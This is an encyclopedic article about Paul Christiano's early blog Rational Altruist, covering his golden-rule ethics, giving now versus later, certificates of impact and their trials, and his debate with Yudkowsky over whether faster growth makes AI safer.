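# Rational Altruist: Paul Christiano's early blog on altruism and AI

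## The blog and the ethics behind it

Rational Altruist was a blog where Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, published essays in 2013 and 2014 about how to do good. He focused mainly on the far future, thousands to millions of years ahead, when he expects most people to live. The blog's tagline was "Adventures of a would-be do-gooder". The essays belong to the early literature of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Some discuss practical questions, such as whether to donate this year or invest the money, and others discuss how machine intelligence would affect the long-run future. Christiano later became a leading researcher in AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their developers or users want.

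Christiano was a graduate student at the time. Stafforini (2014), in *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, introduced him as a Berkeley computer scientist interested in algorithms and quantum computing, who had studied mathematics at MIT and competed for the United States at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He was also a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and an adviser to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good.

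His readers came from the same small community. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014) wrote about the importance of the far future, it referred readers to a recorded conversation with Christiano and three others on "flow-through effects", the indirect and longer-run results of helping someone today. Christiano copied several essays to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and to the Effective Altruism Forum, where they are now easier to find than on the original site. The Centre for Effective Altruism reprinted one of the AI essays on its introductory website and added advice on jobs and donations at the end. As late as 2020, Richard Ngo's *EA reading list* recommended sixteen pieces from this blog and a later one, with "My outlook" at the top.

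Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded. He was previously head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and, before that, head of alignment at OpenAI (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and wrote that he would serve on its Safety and Security Committee (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

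### The posts and their dates

The earliest main essays date from February 2013. The ones that matter most for what follows are these:

- 27 February 2013: *Why might the future be good?*, on whether self-interest or altruism will produce most of the value of the far future.
- 28 February 2013: *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)*, on how much risk a donor should take with savings.
- March 2013: *Giving now vs. later*, on donating against investing.
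- 5 May 2013: *The efficiency of modern philanthropy*, on how the wish for credit skews donors' choices.
- May or early June 2013: "Contributing to tech progress", followed by "My outlook", a short sketch of the altruistic projects he thought valuable.
- 10 June 2013: *The best reason to give later*, on the chance that better opportunities will turn up.
- 13 June 2013: *Against moral advocacy*, on trying to change a society's values for the long run.
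- 11 July 2013: *Altruism and profit*, on whether altruists should support work that markets already reward.
- Between July 2013 and May 2014: "We can probably influence the far future".
- May 2014: *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, on why the distribution of wealth might matter far longer after human-level AI than it has in the past.
- August 2014: *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, on growth, wages and the values that shape the future.
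- 23 August 2014: *The golden rule*, on the source of his moral views.
- November 2014: "Certificates of impact", a proposal for tradable claims to good deeds.

"Certificates of impact" appears to be the last post on Rational Altruist, because it is at the top of the front page, which lists posts from newest to oldest.

Sources disagree on the year *Three impacts* was published. The Centre for Effective Altruism's reprint gives 23 August 2013, while Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography gives 23 August 2014. The later year is almost certainly right, because Christiano mentions in the essay that "Humans Need Not Apply", a video about automation from August 2014, was circulating, and the front page places the essay above the one from May 2014.

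The date of *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*, the blog's most abstract piece of ethics, is also uncertain. The bibliography gives 23 August 2013, but the front page shows nothing between "Altruism and profit" in July and "We can probably influence the far future", and the piece is not among the ten latest posts. It may well date from the spring of 2013 or earlier.

Rational Altruist was one of several blogs Christiano wrote. He put his more technical and philosophical work on another, Ordinary Ideas, and later wrote about AI on Medium, first as AI Control and then as AI Alignment. In a LessWrong post, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he described the AI Control blog as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and credited a grant from the Future of Life Institute. He later published general essays like those on Rational Altruist on The Sideways View,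 including *Integrity for consequentialists* on 14 November 2016.

### What the essays take for granted

In most of the essays, Christiano argues about how to achieve good outcomes and assumes that readers roughly agree on what makes an outcome good. His clearest statement of that assumption is a passing remark in *Why might the future be good?*, where he describes his values as "roughly aggregative", meaning that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. He cares mostly about the very long run because he expects most people to live very far in the future.

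If value adds up across people, and nearly all people live in the far future, then an action's effect on the far future matters far more than its effect on the present, provided anyone can predict that effect. Christiano acknowledges that many thoughtful people doubt anyone can, and "We can probably influence the far future" is his answer to them. The two premises also make the size of the population matter. "A barren universe is not a happy universe," he writes, and he counts the existence of large populations as a huge source of value in its own right.

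He accepts that all of these values are contingent, but he would rather rely on those that come from being human than on those that come from his childhood, and on those from his childhood than on those that come from his current blood sugar. He also reports strong intuitions about reciprocity, which incline him to support what his peers value as well as what he values himself. He wrote an essay about this inclination eighteen months later.

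### The golden rule

Christiano begins *The golden rule* by asking how a widely shared moral principle leads him to unusual ethical views. He thinks that "do unto others as you would have them do unto you" captures most of his moral intuitions, and nearly everyone finds that maxim appealing. Yet his ethics are more consequentialist than most people's (he judges actions by their results), more quantitative, more concerned with future generations, and more favourable to bringing new people into existence.

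The reasoning is easiest to follow from the position of the person being helped. Someone in trouble mostly wants the trouble to end, and cares much less about whether the helper had a fine motive or a special duty, so the maxim favors results. It also favors helping more people. A helper choosing between one stranger and five must imagine being each of the six, and anyone who did not know which of the six they would be would want the helper to save the five. The maxim applies equally across time for much the same reason. A person who lives a thousand years from now will want others to have considered her interests just as much as a person alive today does.

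None of that is new. John Stuart Mill thought the golden rule expressed the complete spirit of utilitarian ethics, and many philosophers have agreed. Christiano is more unusual in applying the rule to people who might never exist. He is glad to exist and would have wanted anyone who could bring that about to do so, so he treats other people's preference for coming into existence as he would want his own treated. R. M. Hare made a closely related argument from the golden rule in a 1970s article about abortion. The argument has always been contentious, because many people think we have strong reasons to make existing people happy but no reason to create new happy people.

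Christiano admits that the preferences of possible people are a problem for his view, and the problem is serious. Applying the golden rule means putting yourself in someone else's place, and a person who never exists has no place to put yourself in. If we count only the preferences of people who will in fact exist, the answer depends on the choice we are trying to assess. If we create Anna, she is glad we did, and if we don't, nobody has a complaint, so either choice turns out to be justified. If we count every possible person, there is no limit to the number of preferences, nearly all of them must go unsatisfied, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against one another.

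A further difficulty is that a being can want to exist without having a life worth living. Christiano's earlier essay *Why might the future be good?* lists a world of "minds which crave survival but experience no joy" among the futures to avoid. Such minds would want to come into existence as much as anyone, so the golden rule supports creating them unless something besides preference also counts, presumably the happiness that figures in his aggregative values.

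The general concern with the far future depends less on the contested step than one might fear, because a great many people will probably live then whatever we do, and the ordinary golden rule already covers them. But the claim that a larger population is better, other things equal, needs either that step or a separate argument for aggregative values. A reader who rejects both can still agree with Christiano about improving the lives of future people, though they will disagree with him about how bad it would be if no future people existed.

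### Judging a theory by what follows from its advice

A common objection to consequentialism is that a person who always does whatever has the best results seems like a bad friend, since he would reveal your secret if telling it did slightly more good. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a LessWrong post on a related theme, attributes objections of this kind to short-sighted goals or poor decision theories rather than to consequentialism itself. Christiano's *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* has a similar aim. It describes a theory, which he calls T-consequentialism, that recommends whichever action would have the best consequences if T-consequentialism were to recommend it.

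When a friend is deciding whether to tell you a secret, they know roughly what sort of person you are. If your theory recommended betraying such secrets, the friend would not have trusted you, and you would have had no secret to betray. Recommending betrayal therefore has worse consequences than recommending loyalty, so the theory recommends loyalty.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how this differs from ordinary act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results. Suppose the friend's confiding did 10 units of good, and passing the secret on now would do 3 more, after allowing for the risk of discovery. An act consequentialist who already knows the secret tells it, because telling adds 3 units and the 10 are already in the past. T-consequentialism compares two whole histories. If it recommends silence, the friend confides and the total is 10. If it recommends telling,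 the friend foresees this with probability *p* and says nothing, for a total of 0; otherwise the total is 13. The expected value of recommending telling is therefore 13(1 − *p*), which drops below 10 once *p* exceeds 3/13, or about 23 percent. A friend with even a modest ability to tell who is trustworthy could meet that threshold.

Rule consequentialism is an older remedy for the same trouble. It typically selects the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and people are then supposed to follow that code. *The role(s) of rules in consequentialist ethics* (Hooker, 2020) discusses this approach alongside judging acts directly. The standard objection is that people would have to follow a rule even when breaking it would plainly be better. Christiano's theory has no code and assesses one recommendation in one situation, in as much detail as the situation has. It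 doesn't depend on what would happen if everybody accepted a set of rules that most people in fact reject. It can recommend breaking a promise, as long as the other person would have been happy to deal with someone who breaks promises in just those circumstances.

Christiano argues that the theory cannot defeat itself, because if it had recommended anything else, the consequences would by definition have been worse. That seems right if we change one recommendation and hold the others fixed. It doesn't obviously follow for the whole set, because changing two recommendations together might bring a gain that changing either alone would not. It is also unclear what it would mean for a theory, which is an abstract object, to have recommended something different. We could imagine only your behaviour changing, or the behaviour of everyone who reasons as you do.

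The 2016 essay *Integrity for consequentialists* returns to the friend's secret and offers a practical rule. When Christiano considers an option, he pretends that picking it causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who picks it. In terms of the sum above, he sets *p* to 1. He defends this by listing what shapes people's expectations of him: their past dealings with him, their dealings with people like him, his reputation, their reasoning about what he would do, and their reading of his character. Each gives him some reason to act with integrity, and because together they account for all of those expectations, he thinks the pretence leads to roughly the right decision. But some of these reasons count only under a decision theory he accepts, in which a choice can matter through its correlation with other people's choices and predictions as well as through what it causes. Someone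 who considers only what a choice causes would still have some of these reasons, mainly reputation.

One commenter objected that an ideal utilitarian would already allow for the effect of every action on other people's trust, so integrity could only be a rule of thumb for limited humans, and perhaps not the best one. Christiano answered that such an ideal is self-defeating, and pointed to Parfit's hitchhiker, a man stranded in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if she can see that he will pay her once they reach town. If he is sure to decide on arrival that paying no longer does him any good, she will leave him in the desert. The commenter replied that even if the best results come from not being a utilitarian, that doesn't change which results are best. The two were probably talking about different things. The hitchhiker is no problem for consequentialism as a standard for ranking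 outcomes, but Christiano wanted advice for someone living among people who can partly tell what he intends, and there the hitchhiker is a problem.

About six years after the essay, Christiano added a comment saying that he still broadly endorsed it but had grown more sympathetic to moral norms that don't rest on consequences. He thought his earlier efforts to fit those norms into a consequentialist justification had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error".

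## When to give, and how to pay for good work

A donor could give money away this year, or invest it and give a larger sum later. When Christiano wrote about this choice in March 2013, people who favoured giving at once often argued that the benefits of giving compound too. A family that gets help becomes more productive, and other people benefit from what it produces. The world's poorest can earn more than 20 percent a year on what they invest, while shares earn about 5 percent after inflation, so a dollar seems to grow faster in a poor village than in the donor's account.

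### The multiplier and the interest rate

In "Giving now vs. later", Christiano accepts these figures but thinks the high return lasts only a while. The benefits of a gift spread to more and more people, who put them to ordinary uses, and the benefits then grow only as fast as the world economy. Gains in one field can outgrow the economy indefinitely only if the return in that field, multiplied by the share of it that people reinvest there, exceeds the economy's growth rate. Suppose schooling returns 20 percent a year and people put a tenth of that back into schools. The gains within education then grow by only 2 percent a year, slower than an economy growing at 3 percent.

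A donor therefore gets the early burst of growth once, whether they give this year or in ten years. The size of the burst determines what Christiano calls the multiplier, the good done by a donated dollar relative to a dollar spent in the economy at large. If the benefits grow 5 percent faster than the economy for 15 years and then at the normal rate, the multiplier is about 2. In *What is the return on giving?*, Christiano (2013) apparently put a similar measure at around 10 for traditional charity and between 100 and 1,000 for the best opportunities, though those figures come from an AI-generated abstract.

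A donor who waits a year earns another year of the market return, *r*, but loses a year of growth at the economy's rate, *g*. So the donor should give now only if the multiplier is falling by more than about *r* − *g* a year. If *r* is 5 percent and *g* is 3 percent, waiting a year multiplies the gift's value by 1.05/1.03, a gain of about 1.9 percent. If the multiplier drops from 10 to 9.9, the delayed gift is worth 9.9 × 1.019, or about 10.1, so the donor should wait. If it drops to 9.5, the delayed gift is worth only about 9.7, so the donor should give now.

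One reader replied that real interest rates rarely exceed world growth of about 3 percent. That is a fair objection to Christiano's phrase "bank account", but his figure of 5 percent is for shares, so the donor has to accept the risk of shares to get the gain.

Wiblin (2015), in *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later*, worked through the argument with a return on aid that starts at 20 percent and falls to 3 percent over nine years. He found that investing took about 40 years to catch up with giving now. Carl Shulman pointed out in a comment that this compared giving now with never giving. A donor who invests for one year and then gives is ahead by the ninth year, because the delayed gift also earns the high early returns. But Wiblin also noted that waiting never catches up if the best opportunities become 2 percent less cost-effective each year. Much of the disagreement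 about when to give to the poor therefore depends on whether this decline is above or below 2 percent a year.

*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which draws on data published in 2025, has a more direct estimate for cash gifts. Income at the world's 10th percentile rose by 2.62 percent a year over 35 years, while global shares returned about 5.2 percent a year over 125 years. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, waiting gains about 2.5 percent a year. However, its author acknowledged in the comments that GiveWell sometimes assumes doubling someone's income cuts the value of an extra dollar by about two-thirds. Under that assumption, the gain from waiting shrinks to about 1 percent a year, and a 1 percent yearly risk of losing the money would cancel it.

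The author's evidence suggests that, at least for a few years, charities that do better than cash don't run short of good uses for money sooner. GiveWell recommended three charities in 2015 that it rated 5 to 10 times as effective as cash, and seven in 2018 that it rated 5 to 15 times as effective.

### Who looks after the money

The reasoning about limits on the growth of good deeds also applies to fortunes. An investor whose wealth grew faster than the economy forever would eventually own all of it. In practice, Christiano says, investors withdraw their money or die, and few leave heirs who keep investing the same way. A patient donor has to keep the money invested for longer than these investors do.

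He acknowledges several obstacles to saving money and giving it later. A donor's future self may prefer to keep the money, and it is hard to build an institution that will carry out the same mission after the donor dies. American tax law at the time let donors deduct gifts worth up to half of a year's income, which penalised people who saved up for one large gift. Giving also encourages others to give. His main remedy is the donor-advised fund, an account at a charity where the donor gives up the money and takes the tax deduction at once but recommends grants later. These funds typically charged about 0.6 percent a year on top of normal management fees. That would use up almost a third of the 1.9 percent in the example above, so he imagined a cheaper fund run by people with shared values, each of whom would name a like-minded successor.

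Few such funds have succeeded. Christiano doesn't think this is strong evidence, because few people have seriously tried to build one, and because modern communication makes it easier to find a successor even if only one person in a million shares your values. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A rational altruist punch in the stomach* disagreed, saying there was no case at all for perpetual funds. Philip Trammell, an economist who has written at length in favour of patient giving, suggested that many of the failed charities may never have been meant to last. The commenter replied that they almost certainly were, since most had clans or religious bodies behind them. If so, a plan to save for centuries looks much weaker than a plan to save for ten or twenty years, which one careful person can supervise.

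### Waiting to learn

In June 2013 Christiano argued that donors would soon know more, which he considered a far better reason to wait. People had rigorously assessed only a small fraction of existing charities, and an even smaller fraction of the things a charity might do. Political advocacy and work to steer technology might have very large effects that nobody yet understood. Effective altruists' best guesses were already several times more cost-effective than their earlier ones. If you expect to find a charity ten times better within ten years, he wrote, giving to the present one is "only marginally better than wasting money altogether". An improvement of that size would far outweigh the 1 or 2 percent a year at stake in the earlier essay.

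He then considered what the movement would lose if its members stopped giving. Donations showed outsiders that effective altruists meant what they said. They also got charities to cooperate, since few would open their books to GiveWell if it directed $100,000 a year, but many would if it directed $10 million. And they gave people a reason to start the kind of charity that effective altruists wanted to fund. Christiano thought that well-publicised donor-advised funds could provide most of these benefits, especially if organisations like GiveWell controlled or supervised them and made occasional small grants. He admitted that this answer had a weakness, since people who run charities don't much care how much money will be available in 20 years.

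In *Multiplier Isn't Reason Not To Wait*, the economist Robin Hanson quoted Christiano's earlier sentence about social signals as an example of an unreasonable argument for giving now. A later gift can have good side effects too, so side effects favour giving now only if they are shrinking over time or compound faster than money does. That may well have been true for a young movement, since a few early donors can attract others, who attract more. Christiano counted movement building and research on the effects of AI as the two plausible exceptions to his advice.

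Learning posed a harder problem because it comes mostly from what people do and very little from the passage of time. If everyone waited for better information, nobody would produce any. Christiano therefore wanted donors to keep paying for research and exploratory projects, which he thought were short of money, and to delay most other giving. He thought donors learned a lot from GiveWell's research but little from handing out more mosquito nets. In the June essay, he recommended changing what donors fund now at least as much as delaying donations.

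Later writers mostly kept this structure. Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, thought that learning should outweigh everything else for most effective altruists, because we have no good way to forecast the long-run effects of our actions. MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate* (2019), was more divided. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper, he tentatively thought that opportunities are getting worse while our ability to recognise good ones is improving. He also warned that donors' values may change while they wait.

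### Saving as a way to influence the far future

Trammell's worry about forecasting applies to anyone who, like Christiano, cares mostly about the far future. In *We can probably influence the far future*, Christiano (2014) tried to get around it with a simple argument. Suppose there is a good chance that people will someday have an opportunity to influence the long run predictably. Those who want to use that opportunity will be able to do more with it if they have more resources. So building up those resources today, such as by investing, already has a predictable effect on the far future, even if the saver doesn't know what the opportunity will be.

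The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes several things. The resources have to last until the opportunity comes, and whoever controls them then must still want roughly what the saver wants. They also have to recognise the opportunity, or by the same argument they would go on saving and nobody would ever spend. General prosperity isn't enough, because it also helps people with opposite aims. Christiano had some reason to expect patient people to gain influence over time, which belongs with his views on values.

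Trammell would have patient donors save for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. When 80,000 Hours asked him whether they should spend heavily on the coronavirus crisis, he doubted it, because most of the damage would fall within a few years and governments were already willing to pay. The arrival of human-level AI is the obvious candidate, because it might determine how influence is distributed for a very long time.

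The timing argument changes if that event is close. In 2013 Christiano had already made an exception for AI research because he saw a modest probability of a surprising transition relatively soon. Under his rule, if *r* − *g* is about 2 percent, a yearly chance of a little over 2 percent that an opportunity will vanish is enough to favour giving now. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within ten years, and that safety research will be useless afterwards, should expect the value of funding that research to fall by almost 7 percent a year.

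A reader of a Forum *Summary* of MacAskill's paper asked for the 2019 date to go in the title, since the paper came before ChatGPT and the rapid progress that has changed the value of donating now. In the discussion of *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a commenter suggested that if the present is a turning point in history, it may be a uniquely good time to spend on the long-run future, while donors to the poor could still do better by waiting. That nearly reverses the position of 2013, when concern for the far future was a main reason for patience. But a donor might still want to hold some wealth until AI arrives if it will buy more influence then.

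### Certificates of impact

A charity can't pay salaries today with money that a donor plans to give in 2040. Donors' motives also cause problems. Christiano had argued in "The efficiency of modern philanthropy" that people who want approval choose projects that will look good in retrospect and neglect work whose results are distant or hard to measure. In a November 2014 post on *Rational Altruist*, he proposed a market that would let one person do a good deed and another pay for it at a different time.

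Anyone who does something good can "mint" a certificate for it by making a public statement. Donors who use the system should value a certificate only if whoever did the work issued it and it is the only certificate for that work. They should be as willing to buy such a certificate as to do the good deed themselves, so a donor who would spend $100 to make something happen should pay $100 to someone who has already done it. The seller gives up credit for the deed. When the programmer Ben Kuhn sold half the impact of a blog post, he told readers in *Explaining impact purchases* to consider the post only half as much of a good deed.

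Owners can divide certificates and resell them. Investors might pay for work on a malaria vaccine, receive certificates if it succeeds, and sell them to a foundation that cares about malaria but can't judge vaccine research in advance. A patient donor could sell certificates today, invest the money, and buy others next year.

Christiano argued that if everyone who values some result used the system, the price of a certificate would equal the cost of producing one more unit of that result. Anyone able to produce it for less than the price could sell certificates at a profit, and anyone spending more than the price to produce it would save money by buying certificates instead.

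But all units sell at the same price, including those that cost very little. Suppose three equally good deeds cost $20, $50 and $100, and each certificate sells for $100. Donors pay $300 for deeds that cost $170, and the sellers gain $130. If the $20 deed would have happened anyway, the donors get nothing for their $100. Christiano's example is a group of particle physicists who can hardly avoid doing some cosmology. He thought the problem would be worst for the system's first users, but he guessed that many cheap good deeds go undone because nobody rewards them. The physicists might not write up their results for cosmologists unless someone paid them to, and he considered encouraging such work more important than the transfer of wealth.

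Harmful projects are a more serious difficulty, which Ofer raised on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 in "Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects". A certificate's price can't fall below zero, even if the project does harm. Imagine a project with an even chance of doing $100 of good or $200 of harm. It does $50 of harm on average, but its certificate is worth $50 beforehand, because an investor can sell it for $100 if things go well and throw it away if they don't. Christiano's design has this problem because he wanted buyers to judge work in hindsight. Buyers could refuse to pay more than a project was worth when it began, allowing for the harm it might have done, but they would then need to make the kind of forecast that certificates were supposed to spare them.

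### What the trials showed

Christiano tested the idea within months, together with Katja Grace, a researcher who also works on the future of AI. In *USD10k of experimental EA funding*, Christiano and Grace (2015) offered to spend $10,000 on completed projects in ten rounds of $1,000 each. Sellers had to name the lowest payment they would accept to undo the good their project had done, and an auction gave them a reason to answer truthfully.

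The first round drew eight submissions, three of which the organisers found too hard to evaluate. They bought half of Kuhn's post on donation matching for $600 and 3 percent of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties for readers of a Harry Potter fan novel for $400. They explained how they compared the two in *Impact purchase first round results* (2015). They estimated that a full understanding of donation matching might be worth $6,000 a year to effective altruist fundraising, and that Kuhn's post supplied perhaps a thirtieth of that understanding. Counting three years of benefits, they valued the post at $600. For the parties, they estimated that each of the roughly 1,300 attendees would add perhaps $15 in later donations, and credited Habryka with a quarter of the total, or about $5,000. They used these figures only to rank projects, and warned readers not to take them too seriously.

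By the third round other people were buying too. According to *Impact purchase round 3*, sellers received $2,600, and the organisers resold $700 of earlier purchases. They sold their share of the parties for $300, a quarter less than they had paid. In the same round they paid $1,700 for a seventieth of the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne, which values the whole at $119,000. Another buyer paid $200 for 0.4 percent, which values it at $50,000. The two prices stayed this far apart because there were too few buyers to bring them together.

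The project had spent half its budget by December. Christiano announced in *Final round of the impact purchase* (2015) that the last $5,000 would go out in one simplified round, without the auction rules meant to reward honesty. Those rules had made the process much more burdensome for everyone, and they worked poorly with more than one buyer. Few new people were applying. The trial was too small to show whether certificates would work at scale, but it did show that judging a finished project can take more effort than a small payment justifies, even when nobody has to predict anything.

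A much larger sale came in May 2021, when Noora Health, a nonprofit that trains new mothers in South Asian hospitals, auctioned a non-fungible token (a unique digital item recorded on a blockchain). According to *Certificate of impact*, Paul Graham, a technology investor who had supported the group for years, won with a bid of 1,337 ether, then worth $5.23 million. In *An NFT That Saves Lives*, Graham (2021) cited a study of 133,733 families at 28 hospitals, which found that the programme saves 9 babies per 1,000 live births.

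The sale was closer to a very large donation with a collectible attached than to Christiano's proposal. Graham was paying for lives that Noora would save with his money, whereas a certificate covers work already done. The terms of Noora Health's *Save Thousands of Lives* also ruled out any ownership of the group's work, so Graham got no claim to the good deed that he could resell.

The price of such tokens at the time also worried people who liked the original idea. In the comments on Christiano's essay, one reader feared that buyers would bid for certificates only because they expected others to pay more, so prices would stop reflecting the good done. He suggested that each owner should have to sell to anyone who offered more than the last price, with the whole increase going to the person who did the work. Another reader objected that this would remove the reward for spotting good work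 early. They were arguing over the hope of a resale profit, which an investor in a vaccine needs but which also attracts speculators.

Later organisers still paid for work after it was done, but experimented with other parts of the scheme. The best evidence on whether such payments cause more good work comes from a 2022 contest. Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* reports that only 3 of 20 valid submissions were new articles, which the organisers felt fairly sure they had helped bring about. The other 17 already existed, which fits Christiano's expectation that early buyers would pay for many deeds that would have happened anyway. The funding platform Manifund ran impact markets for forecasting projects in 2023 and for grants from the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2024. Investors in these markets could back a project at the start in the hope that a funder would buy its certificates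 later.

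## Whether faster progress or better values improve the long-run future

Science, technology and economic growth are obvious candidates for a donor's money, since they have made most people's lives longer and richer. Christiano favoured funding technology in two 2013 essays, "Contributing to tech progress" and "Altruism and profit", but he was more doubtful in "How useful is 'Progress'?", from the same year. In "On progress and prosperity", posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2014, he argued that speeding up progress as a whole does little for the far future.

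### Arriving sooner at the same place

Many of Christiano's friends and colleagues reasoned that progress had made life better, so further progress would probably make the future better too. He agrees that progress has helped but rejects the extrapolation. Once we know why two things have been correlated, we can ask whether the same cause will still operate, and the correlation itself adds little. Progress has made life better because better technology benefits people at the time and helps them develop still better technology later. So progress today benefits later generations mainly through the further progress it causes.

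That chain has to end. If the world economy grew by 3 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would become about 10¹²⁸ times larger. The galaxy has only about 10⁶⁸ atoms, so each atom would have to be worth 10⁶⁰ times today's economy. Christiano borrowed a calculation of this kind from Robin Hanson. Ten thousand years is short compared with the billions of years the sun has left, so on this view most people will live after progress has levelled off. It will hardly matter to them whether their ancestors reached that level a century earlier. Christiano writes that if someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more fun, but in the long run the same things would have happened 100 years sooner.

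Christiano argues that faster progress does little to reduce the risk of permanent disaster, even if a more advanced society can cope better with disasters. In his view, people create nearly all the dangers that could permanently ruin the future, mostly by developing new technology, so faster progress brings the problems sooner at almost the same rate as the solutions. He thinks fast growth might also make a society work better at each level of technology, but he considers this speculative because the historical evidence would have to separate the effects of growing quickly from the effects of being rich.

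One commenter thought the main threats were external, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and hostile aliens. Christiano put the total risk from these at less than 0.01 percent a year. The commenter replied that even 0.01 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over a thousand years. That is true, but the benefit of faster progress depends on how much of that risk it removes. If humanity needs a thousand years to make itself safe and we speed everything up by one year, we avoid one year of exposure, which reduces the total risk by 0.01 percentage points.

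The philosopher Toby Ord treated the issue more generally in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make the long-run future go well. He imagines every kind of progress happening a year sooner and asks what happens at the end of human history. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because the sun burns out, we skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality, which may be much higher. If progress itself brings about the end, for instance through a weapon that someone eventually invents, the end also comes a year sooner, so we lose a year at today's quality without gaining one at the end.

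If history had four periods, with a quality of life of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the total would be 10. Advancing progress by one period would change these to 2, 3, 4 and 5 if the end date stayed fixed, for a total of 14. If the end also came one period sooner, only 2, 3 and 4 would remain, for a total of 9. Ord doesn't say which case is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. But even in the favourable case, the gain from a one-year advance is limited to the difference in value between one late year and one early year. If the future lasts a million years at a high standard of living, that is at most about a millionth of its value. Reducing the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth about 100 such years.

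Christiano therefore considers differential progress, meaning faster progress on solving problems relative to progress that creates them, about ten times as important as overall progress. He would rather improve people's understanding of where AI is going than make AI arrive sooner, and he prefers better collective decisions to more automation. In the comments he guessed that the social sciences help on average by this standard, while the hard sciences do harm. Ord points out that if speeding up everything would be bad but speeding up some parts would be good, then speeding up the remaining parts must be even worse.

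The essays in favour of technology are mostly compatible with this, because their claims can hold over a shorter period. Christiano says that growth and technology should probably be overwhelming concerns for anyone who cares only about the next few generations, and he thinks society underestimates their benefits. He found it painful to be on the anti-progress side of an argument. But someone who shares his far-future values can't justify funding a technology just because it is progress. They need to know which problems it will help solve and which it will create.

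### Would slower growth make AI safer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further in 2013 and argued that slower economic growth might be better for humanity. Growth lets more people and computers work on AI at the same time. He thought this would speed up work on unsafe AI more than work on safety, because safety requires a series of insights that each depend on earlier ones. If so, people in a faster-growing economy would have fewer of those insights by the time they could build dangerous AI.

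Christiano replied that this argument depends on five claims. The type of AI people build has to be the main thing that determines the future. That AI has to arrive fairly soon, with the relevant work already under way. Whether an AI is safe has to depend on a theory of how to keep its goals stable. The main difficulty in developing that theory has to be the number of steps that must be done in sequence. And a small change in growth has to noticeably affect how many people work in parallel. He gave each claim at most a 50 percent chance, and all five together less than 1 percent. Even if they were all true, he guessed that an extra 1 percent of economic activity in one year would make the future only about 0.002 percent worse. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm of 0.00002 percent, which many other effects of growth could outweigh.

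Yudkowsky thought Christiano had made a simple argument look improbable by splitting it into many parts. He thought the claim about timing was unnecessary, and he treated the third and fourth claims as one. He gave odds of at least 5 to 1 that the type of AI would be decisive, 2 to 1 or better on the combined claim about safety, and 10 to 1 on the effect of growth. Together, these odds imply a probability of about 50 percent at the low end, while Christiano's estimate was less than 1 percent.

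They also disagreed about what else growth does. Christiano argued that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including education, science and better government. It doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less than proportionally. He concluded that growth should be good on balance as long as most people are trying to do good things. Yudkowsky wanted a specific account of how better education or more capital would improve the outcome if an AI rapidly improved itself and took control. Christiano thought the problem was demanding detailed stories about the future, since war or poor decisions could make AI go badly in many ways.

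Christiano had the better argument for 2013, when little of the relevant AI work seemed to be happening yet, as he noted. He asked whether anyone thought economic growth in 1600 mattered mainly because it changed how many people worked on AI in parallel. But he also said the direct effect of growth depends on how close it is to the AI work. Yudkowsky's argument therefore becomes stronger as AI approaches and takes up more of the economy's investment, though it still relies on his claim that safety research is harder to do in parallel.

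### Why selection might favour patience

If faster progress mostly changes when people reach an advanced society, the quality of that society depends heavily on what they want. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano contrasts two reasons for optimism. One is that people pursuing their own interests bargain with one another and create a world that is good to live in, which gives us reason to improve markets and governments. The other is that some people are altruistic and deliberately use their influence to make the world good, which gives us reason to spread altruism or help altruists gain influence.

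Christiano disagrees with the common expectation that competition will eliminate altruism over time. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist has no reason to spend everything on making people happy today and let the other take over. Both should begin by surviving, acquiring resources and defending themselves, and the altruist can spend her share later. Natural selection would then favor neither of them.

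History looks different, he wrote, partly because animals don't plan far ahead. They have drives to eat, fight and reproduce, and evolution favours the drives that lead to more descendants. Organisations have a similar problem. Those that value growth for its own sake expand easily, while others struggle to expand without compromising their aims. The second reason is value drift, the change in values between generations or between successive managers. Parents can't choose their children's values, and a foundation has to hire from the people available, so its aims gradually move towards theirs. Christiano thought machine intelligence might solve both problems by letting people build successors that plan ahead and keep the values they were given.

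Selection would then favour patience. Patient investors save more, people who care about the future may have more children, and patient political groups give up victories today to influence government in the next century. If patient people held 1 percent of all wealth and their fortunes grew by 4 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 1 percent, they would own half of all wealth after about 160 years. Christiano called this tendency "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

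Patient people don't necessarily have good values, so Christiano also needed a view about what they want. He thought people become more public-spirited when they think about the distant future, and that most would want their values to improve with reflection. He also thought that even people who favour their own nation or family rarely want most of civilisation's resources for themselves. He guessed that a future based on a successful bargain among humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps 10 times worse than one based on his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admitted that his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

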